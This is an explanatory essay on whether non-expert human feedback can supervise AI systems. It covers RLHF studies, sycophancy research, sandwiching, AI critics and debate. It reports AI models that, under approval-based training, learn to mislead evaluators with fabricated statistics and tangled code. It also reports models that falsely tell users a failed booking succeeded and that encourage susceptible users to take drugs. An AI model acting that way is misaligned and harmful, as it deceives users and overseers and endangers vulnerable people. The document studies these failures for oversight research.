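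Lang and Forré proposed getting that knowledge from large AI models. One model would identify the features actually present, and an adapted version would estimate which of them a person would notice. They suggested telling this second model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the first model in the hope that it would miss the same things people do. They called this the most speculative part of their proposal and ran no experiments on it. Developers would also find it hard to check. If the first model reported a vulnerability that didn't exist, the system could conclude that the evaluators had missed it and override their correct judgment.

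## What happens when a system is trained on approval from people who cannot check it?

If uncorrected, the mistakes that evaluators share do more harm in training than in a survey, because training adjusts the answers towards whatever evaluators reward. A weakness for confident answers may barely affect a survey's results, since nobody is adjusting the answers to exploit it.

Suppose a model can answer medical questions in two styles. Its plain answers admit doubt, while its persuasive answers sound certain and sometimes cite invented statistics. The evaluators can't look anything up, so they often go by how an answer sounds. The figures in this example are made up:

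| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 60% |
| Approval when correct | 80% | 90% |
| Approval when wrong | 30% | 70% |
| Approval overall | 65% | 82% |

Before training, the model uses the persuasive style 10% of the time. About 69% of its answers are correct and evaluators approve of 67%, so approval underestimates accuracy by only about two points. But if training makes the model use the persuasive style every time, approval rises to 82% while accuracy falls to 60%. The share of answers that are wrong but approved rises from 11% to 28%.

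The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used would limit this shift but not reverse it, however strong it is. If the reward is the approval rate, the policy with the best penalised score multiplies the odds of the persuasive style by e^(0.17/β), where 0.17 is the gap in approval and β is the strength of the penalty. The model would use the persuasive style 21% of the time with β at 0.2, and 77% with β at 0.05.

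With better checking, the same training would make the model more accurate instead of less. If evaluators approved 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, whatever their style, plain answers would get 68% approval and persuasive ones 59%.

### Convincing arguments and tangled programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect on real evaluators, using two tasks for which they already had the right answers. In one, a language model answered a question about a long passage, usually a story, by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

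For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks had little time, but they had relevant skills and a reason to try, because the researchers had dropped candidates who did badly during practice and paid more for correct judgements.

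These evaluators judged the results but didn't supply the training reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests.

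Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
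| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the reward based on earlier judgements, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540).

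Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option and then the other. After training, it defended one option throughout, sometimes with fabricated statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full tests, but it was laid out clearly enough for evaluators to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the full tests, but it passed all three tests the evaluators wrote.

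### Training on the right answers

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. They then had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the original rewards. On the reading task, the model had learned to pick the right option but not to argue for it well, so evaluators more often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether the code worked.

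In the control, reinforcement learning with a correct reward misled people far less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem. The control isn't a remedy, because a developer who had all the right answers wouldn't need evaluators to approve them. It also doesn't explain why the original rewards were so poor.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a likely reason in the code. The reward models scored arguments about the passages but had no access to the passages. During training, the language model was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check these shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question.

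Under those conditions, a model can't learn to be right, and the reward model can't detect whether it is. Training can only make the model's arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could read the full passages and reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they again withheld the full passages from the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

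Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers after the corrected training. They didn't retrain the programming model either. Its training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything. But the human evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, while the reward models couldn't consult it at all. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF and better evidence about the extreme case in which the judge can't see the passage.

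### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues didn't dispute that training on approval gives a system an incentive to mislead people. They noted that this had already happened in products whose developers had trained on user ratings. These ratings are attractive as a reward because they are free to the developer and never run out.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training with simulated users. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

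In one setting, a user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage the user from taking the trip by mentioning the weather. The incentive is the same as in the example of the clean installation log, but here a language model actually learned the behaviour.

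In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Simulated users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training. With other simulated users, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when asked whether to try something harmful.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2% of users gave that reward. The model learned to encourage those users to take drugs and still gave appropriate advice to everyone else. It identified them from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers found the same effect when the background didn't include those descriptions.

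The other 98% of users can't outvote the 2%, because they rate different conversations. If encouraging the susceptible users raises their approval from 20% to 90%, average approval across all users rises by only 1.4 points, but everyone else's approval stays the same, so training still favours encouraging them. Contractors are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that are common among contractors.

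The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and more often steered people away from making them. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even at 75% of the training data. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to say what people like or believe instead of what is true, often didn't change after training, including when only 2% of users were susceptible.

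These users were programs, and the researchers had designed the programs' feedback to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what can happen when a system is trained on such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with real users in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and on 28 April OpenAI started to restore the earlier version.

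In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial explanation, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

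OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The ratings probably contributed, but we can't tell how much.

According to OpenAI, the update did well on its standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers inside OpenAI, who were used to judging how its models should behave, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

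The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped train the model. If users liked flattery enough to reward it in training, they would probably like it in the test too.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Training on ratings leads to sycophancy only if people rate sycophantic answers highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that they did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher than those who got a version that didn't simply take their side. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

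The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

People seem to make similar choices when they can compare chatbots directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

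Other experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a model's default behaviour with its behaviour when instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers to factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

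Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. The objective version scored lower than the strongly sycophantic one on respect (3.66 versus 4.47 out of 5) and on satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed, so we can't conclude that these people preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder. If so, a warmer tone might win back some approval without making it less accurate.

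*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that people found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than its default. They also seemed less keen to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away, sometimes after talking to a chatbot.

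The default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, and slightly improved their accuracy on tasks with a right answer, so sycophantic advice can still be informative.

These results would be compatible if approval rose with agreement up to about the level of current models, then levelled off or fell. Training on average approval would then penalise blunt models without making them ever more flattering. But a minority may want much more flattery than the average person, and Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to treat such a minority differently.

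### How laboratories use the ratings

Companies have continued to experiment with user ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that users gave to answers from Meta's chatbot. The researchers combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so user approval was only part of the reward.

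Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reported that models trained to predict a thumbs-up or a continued conversation were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often skip the thumbs-up button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when they get a final answer, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the prediction favoured flattery too.

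Ratings also depended on things other than taste. The share of positive ratings varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict ratings from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. It could also score an answer higher because the user had been in a good mood earlier in the conversation. After an experiment with these signals failed, the researchers kept them only as additional scores for ranking sample answers.

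In January 2026, Anthropic reported on 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It estimated that Claude might severely undermine a person's own judgement in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to view these conversations favourably at the time. The Decoder reported that they received more thumbs-up ratings than average, though the pattern reversed in some cases.

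*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the research paper on the same conversations, lists a distorted picture of reality among these harms. Ratings detect this harm poorly, because someone who has just come to believe something false has no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating for it.

### Are lay evaluators the problem?

These failures might come from hurried checks and poor rewards, and have little to do with evaluators' lack of expertise. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators knew Python and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the system was trained. The corrected reading experiment also supports this explanation, because feedback from the public was good enough there. Its reward model had learned from votes by ordinary visitors to Chatbot Arena, and training with it raised accuracy to 72% once the reward model could see the passages.

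Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't compared evaluators of different ability. Without that comparison, their results can't separate the effect of expertise from that of time.

The reply works less well for user ratings. ChatGPT's users could spend as long as they liked on answers to their own questions, yet those in the A/B test still seemed to like an update that expert testers had doubts about. In the simulated booking task, an extra hour with the conversation wouldn't have revealed the hidden error. People who talked to a chatbot about their own conflicts already knew far more about what had happened than any outside expert, but they still rated the version that took their side higher.

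Poor rewards are also not a separate explanation when the reward model learns from people who can't check the answers. In the medical example, evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers in the persuasive style. If nothing else changed, that figure would have to fall below about 28% before training favoured the plain style. More time might lower it that far for someone checking an argument against the text of a short story, but it would help a layperson comparing two answers about chest pain much less.

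## Does help from an AI model make non-experts better evaluators?

An evaluator who can't check an answer alone might be able to with help from an AI model that knows more about the subject. A layperson comparing two answers about chest pain could ask an assistant to explain a term, criticise one of the answers or find the source of a statistic. But the assistant may also be wrong, and the layperson has no obvious way to check its help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the demanding standard that the person and the AI together should outperform either one alone.

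### How sandwiching works

To test whether help meets that standard, researchers need a task where the evaluator can't tell what is right but somebody else can. In Cotra's sandwiching design, researchers create this situation by choosing a task on which a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists.

In the design that Bowman and colleagues described, the non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably. They can train it, instruct it or question it, but they can't consult the specialists or anything the specialists have written. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing well. The specialists grade its work only after that, and the researchers use the grades to improve the method before trying again.

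If models come to outperform the best specialists, everyone will be in the position of the non-experts, and nobody will be able to tell for certain whether a method of supervision has worked. In a sandwiching experiment, specialists can still judge this, so researchers can find out which methods fail before models reach that point. The aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly at the first attempt, without grades from specialists, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

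The design assumes that supervising a model that knows more than a layperson is similar to supervising one that knows more than a specialist. The two may differ in some ways. For example, a future model might be much better at making a wrong answer convincing.

### Ten people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their 2022 experiment. The participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of specialists. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other group answered the questions about short stories under the five-minute time limit. Every question had four options.

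Each group had five people, but the researchers left out the best unaided performer in each, who had scored 84% on the exam questions or 89% on the stories. Both had beaten the model, so they didn't fit a design that needs people who know less than it does. The other four in each group answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different questions without it:

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
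|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier work) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method tried, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that a reward model scored highest. A single person working with the model still scored about 10 points higher on both tasks.

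Participants tested the model's responses in several ways. On the exam questions, they checked whether the responses were consistent by asking for individual facts before the answer, or by asking about each option separately and clearing the conversation in between. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

These methods didn't always work. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and help from the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the four people's combined vote on those questions had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, which let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People who supervise a model on questions that nobody can answer would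 not get this feedback.

### Could deference explain the gain?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggested a simpler explanation for part of this result. Participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Deference means accepting a model's answer because the model gave it, without checking it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. When Bowman's team repeated the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern suggests that close questioning wasn't exposing the model's errors, but it isn't conclusive, because people also talk for longer about harder questions. On the story questions, the length of the conversation made no difference.

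Deferring to the model could easily have produced a gain of this size. Unaided participants got 57.2% of the exam questions right. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, because a quarter of the guesses would be right. If that person used the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model got 57.2% of those questions right, as it did on the whole test, its answers would add about 33 points, for a total of 76%. Participants who had the model's help scored 75.4%.

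In this example, the person ignores the model on questions they can answer and accepts its answers to all the others, so nobody detects an error. The pair does better than either alone only because each can answer some questions that the other can't.

The close match is partly luck, because the model may do worse on questions that people also find hard. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, but participants scored 76.8%. They may have done better because they checked the model's claims against the text, which they couldn't do with the exam questions.

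The gain from this rule shrinks as the model improves. It equals the share of questions the person knows, multiplied by how often the model gets those questions wrong. For someone who knows 43% of the answers, and a model that is equally accurate on every kind of question:

| Model alone | Person who answers what they know and defers on the rest | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 points |
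| 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

If the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, there is no gain, however many other questions it gets wrong, because the person accepts all of its wrong answers. Models have improved a great deal since Bowman's experiment. For instance, the small OpenAI model that Yin and colleagues tested scored 78% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam.

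### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would know very few of the answers. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four questions with two options. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always, and the instructions taught them the questioning methods that had seemed to help Bowman's participants.

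Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

On the 192 questions the model got wrong, 72 participants ended up with the right answer, which is 38%. Random guessing would have given 50%. To average 71% overall, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. Compared with accepting every answer, they gained about 9 points by disagreeing with the model when it was wrong and lost about 13 by disagreeing when it was right.

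Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant had answered correctly despite the model's wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer during the conversation and supported the right option. In another 12, the participant seemed to have misclicked, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. People with no training in the subject can therefore detect some errors, but this method depends on the model being inconsistent and would fail if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

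### Reading the case for both answers

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before they started asking questions. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. For example, someone who believes the model is usually right may give too much weight to information that agrees with it.

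People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model swayed them less. After talking to it, they roughly tripled the odds they gave its answer, while the others raised theirs about fivefold.

When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't. This is the most encouraging result in the experiment, since these are the cases where supervision matters. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result. Reading two opposing arguments resembles a single round of debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

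### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment had spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up, so Recchia and colleagues gave a second group internet access and much more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK and paid each at least $840 to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancer read GPT-4's answer and explanation and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without using any other AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

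Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. This may be because the lists were poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, the freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each right answer, but this didn't prevent confidence in wrong answers from rising.

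Recchia and colleagues suspected that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. In one of their examples, people had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and GPT-4's list included checking that these words were correct. Someone who did so would have confirmed part of GPT-4's explanation without learning anything about which translation was better.

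Another possible explanation, besides confirmation bias, is that a quick search seemed to support the wrong answers, in which case people who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have made the same mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the confidence of people who saw GPT-4's answer with that of people who researched the same question without seeing it.

Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who used the internet but no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the freelancers who had GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that AI help lowers good researchers' scores, but there was no sign that it raised the average score.

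The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) cautions that these results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general.

### Written criticism

A model can also help by pointing out flaws in an answer, without giving an answer of its own, because it is often easier to confirm a flaw than to find it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI with summaries that covered one aspect of a story or article. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism, which anyone with the story could check, was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

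The evaluators looked for flaws either alone or with up to eight criticisms written by a model. They found about 50% more flaws with the model's help, though most of the extra ones were minor. They also took slightly longer with help, mainly because they had more criticisms to write down.

Evaluators who accept a model's criticisms without checking them would also report more flaws. To rule this out, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found these planted flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these summaries also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws that evaluators found alone and 71% of those found with help. The help therefore led evaluators to real errors without making them noticeably less careful, but they still missed more than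 half of the planted flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. To create difficult test cases, OpenAI contractors added subtle bugs to working code and recorded what they had done. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

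Half of these contractors had at least five years' experience with Python, so they weren't lay people. But many tasks needed more specific knowledge, such as how a particular software library works, and some contractors clearly lacked it.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They improved on CriticGPT's reviews mostly by deleting comments, and less often added their own. The deletions are useful because false bug reports could lead an evaluator to reject good code. But because contractors added comments less often, they would usually miss an error that CriticGPT had missed.

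Both studies mainly measured how many real problems people reported, not whether their overall judgements improved. Reward models learn from those overall judgements, and someone who finds three minor flaws in one answer but misses a serious error in the other may still prefer the worse answer.

A model's criticism is also limited to the flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes tell that an answer was bad without being able to explain why, and larger models didn't clearly close this gap.

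### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared different kinds of help on the same task, judging whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The raters, recruited through Prolific, could search the web but weren't chosen for their skill at checking facts. An AI checker did the same task by splitting each sentence into claims, searching for evidence, selecting quotations, and giving its reasoning and a verdict.

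The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person. It is hard for people to improve on a model that is better than they are. Recchia and colleagues cited Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that when people were better at the task than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

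Jain and colleagues therefore looked for sentences that people judged more accurately than the AI checker did. They ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the AI checker was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI checker decide the others raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

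The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. A separate group of about 70 people used each kind, and another group worked without help. Only one kind clearly improved accuracy. It showed people the AI checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. People with this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

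Jain and colleagues also separated the sentences that the AI checker had judged correctly from those it had got wrong:

| What people saw | When the AI checker was right | When the AI checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% accurate | 64.0% accurate (no clear change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% accurate | Clearly worse than with no help |
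| Verdict and confidence score | Better than with no help | Worse than with no help |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |

(The figures without help don't quite fit together, since the two in the table imply an average of about 67%, not 69.3%.)

The full explanation helped people most when it was right and misled them most when it was wrong, so it brought no clear improvement overall. Labels warning that the verdict might be incorrect weren't enough to stop people from relying on it, and neither were low confidence scores. A verdict with no explanation or score seemed to mislead people less, though its effect was of borderline statistical significance. Showing two full explanations for opposite verdicts stopped people from deferring to the AI but didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because they had too much to read.

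Quotations may work better because people have to decide for themselves what the quotations mean. The software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, so people didn't have to trust the AI checker to quote accurately. The quotations could also be useful when the verdict was wrong, since the AI checker may have found the right page and misread it. Bowman's participants had found quotations useful in the same way on the story questions.

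This kind of help saves people the work of searching, but they still have to understand what the search finds. A layperson can tell from a quotation in a news article whether a company was founded in 1998, but may not be able to tell from a quotation in a clinical trial whether a drug is safe for a particular patient. The experiment didn't separate easy quotations from technical ones.

### What happened when raters got better

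To get enough votes on each sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the test of quotations with 264 people, including many from the earlier rounds. With majority votes from this group on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round, when the raters were new to the task.

A later round supports this suspicion. By then, unaided people were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Their majority votes on the difficult sentences brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference to these more experienced raters, and the full explanation, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

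Quotations may therefore mostly help beginners. A developer who employs the same evaluators for months might gain as much by giving them practice, at least on a task that people can learn. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the combined figures may be slightly too high.

### What a fair test needs

An evaluator who always agrees with the model scores exactly as well as the model does, so we can say that a method of help improved supervision only if evaluators using it beat that score. Bowman's participants did, but they could have done so by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. A fair test therefore also needs to compare the method with that strategy.

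Researchers can measure this second baseline without recruiting more participants. They can ask participants for an answer and a confidence level before showing them anything from the model, as Recchia and colleagues did. They can then calculate the score each participant would have got by keeping their confident answers and taking the model's answer to every other question. If the help works by exposing errors, participants should beat this score.

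Overall accuracy can also be higher for a less useful evaluator. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. Someone who accepts all its answers is 95% accurate but catches none of its errors. Someone who catches half of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers is only about 93% accurate. The second person is much more useful to a developer looking for the model's errors, because the first person's labels only repeat the model's answers.

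A fair test therefore has to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Both are needed because someone who rejected every answer would catch all the errors. In the Google DeepMind study, separating the results showed that the full explanation was misleading people, which could not be seen in the average.

Reporting separate results for right and wrong answers requires many wrong answers, which become scarce as models improve. In the first experiment, each of Recchia's participants saw one. If a model is right 99% of the time, a participant would have to judge about 100 answers to see one error. Researchers can add more wrong answers to the test, but participants who notice that the model is often wrong will probably trust it less than they would in ordinary use. A test in which half the answers are wrong could therefore make people look much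 more vigilant than they would be with a model that is rarely wrong.

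## Can ordinary people judge a debate between AI systems?

When an AI assistant misleads an evaluator, usually nobody is there to contradict it. In a debate, another AI system argues for the opposite answer and has a reason to expose the assistant's mistakes. The evaluator acts as judge, reading both sides and picking a winner.

### The game and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate as a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Training rewards each system for winning, and one side's win is the other's loss. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer. If false answers kept losing debates during training, the system should have learned to give true ones.

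The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A system defending a false answer must keep its whole case consistent, while its opponent needs to find only one claim that the judge can recognise as false. If one system supports its advice about chest pain with an invented clinical trial, the other can say that the trial doesn't exist, and a layperson can check.

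Training can favour the truth even if judges are sometimes wrong. If judges pick the true answer in 58% of debates, a system wins 58% of the time by defending that answer and 42% of the time by defending the false one, so training favours the truth. If judges are right only 45% of the time, training favours the falsehood. Even if judges are right more often than not overall, a system could learn to be truthful on questions they get right and to lie on the ones they get wrong.

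The premise can also fail because of the debaters. A debater defending a false answer may make a case so tangled that an honest opponent can't point to the mistake, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. A debater may also believe the false answer, in which case it isn't lying and may argue just as well as its opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. An AI judge found models more persuasive when they defended positions they had consistently chosen beforehand, which gives the premise some support. But when another AI model compared arguments side by side, it rated those that went against a model's own position as better.

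### A debate about supersonic aircraft

The same group later tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In one debate, about US aviation policy in the 1970s, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for opposing statements. The true statement was that the US had banned supersonic passenger flights, holding back an existing market. The false one was that the US had only supported exploratory research and had given up after deciding that such flights weren't viable.

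The debater on the true side pointed to Concorde, the British-French airliner that began commercial service in 1976. It added that US regulators had banned civil supersonic flights over the country because of sonic booms, which kept Concorde off profitable routes across America. Its opponent argued that research had failed to produce a reliable supersonic airliner, and that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". Each side then had two more turns to respond, with up to 100 words per turn.

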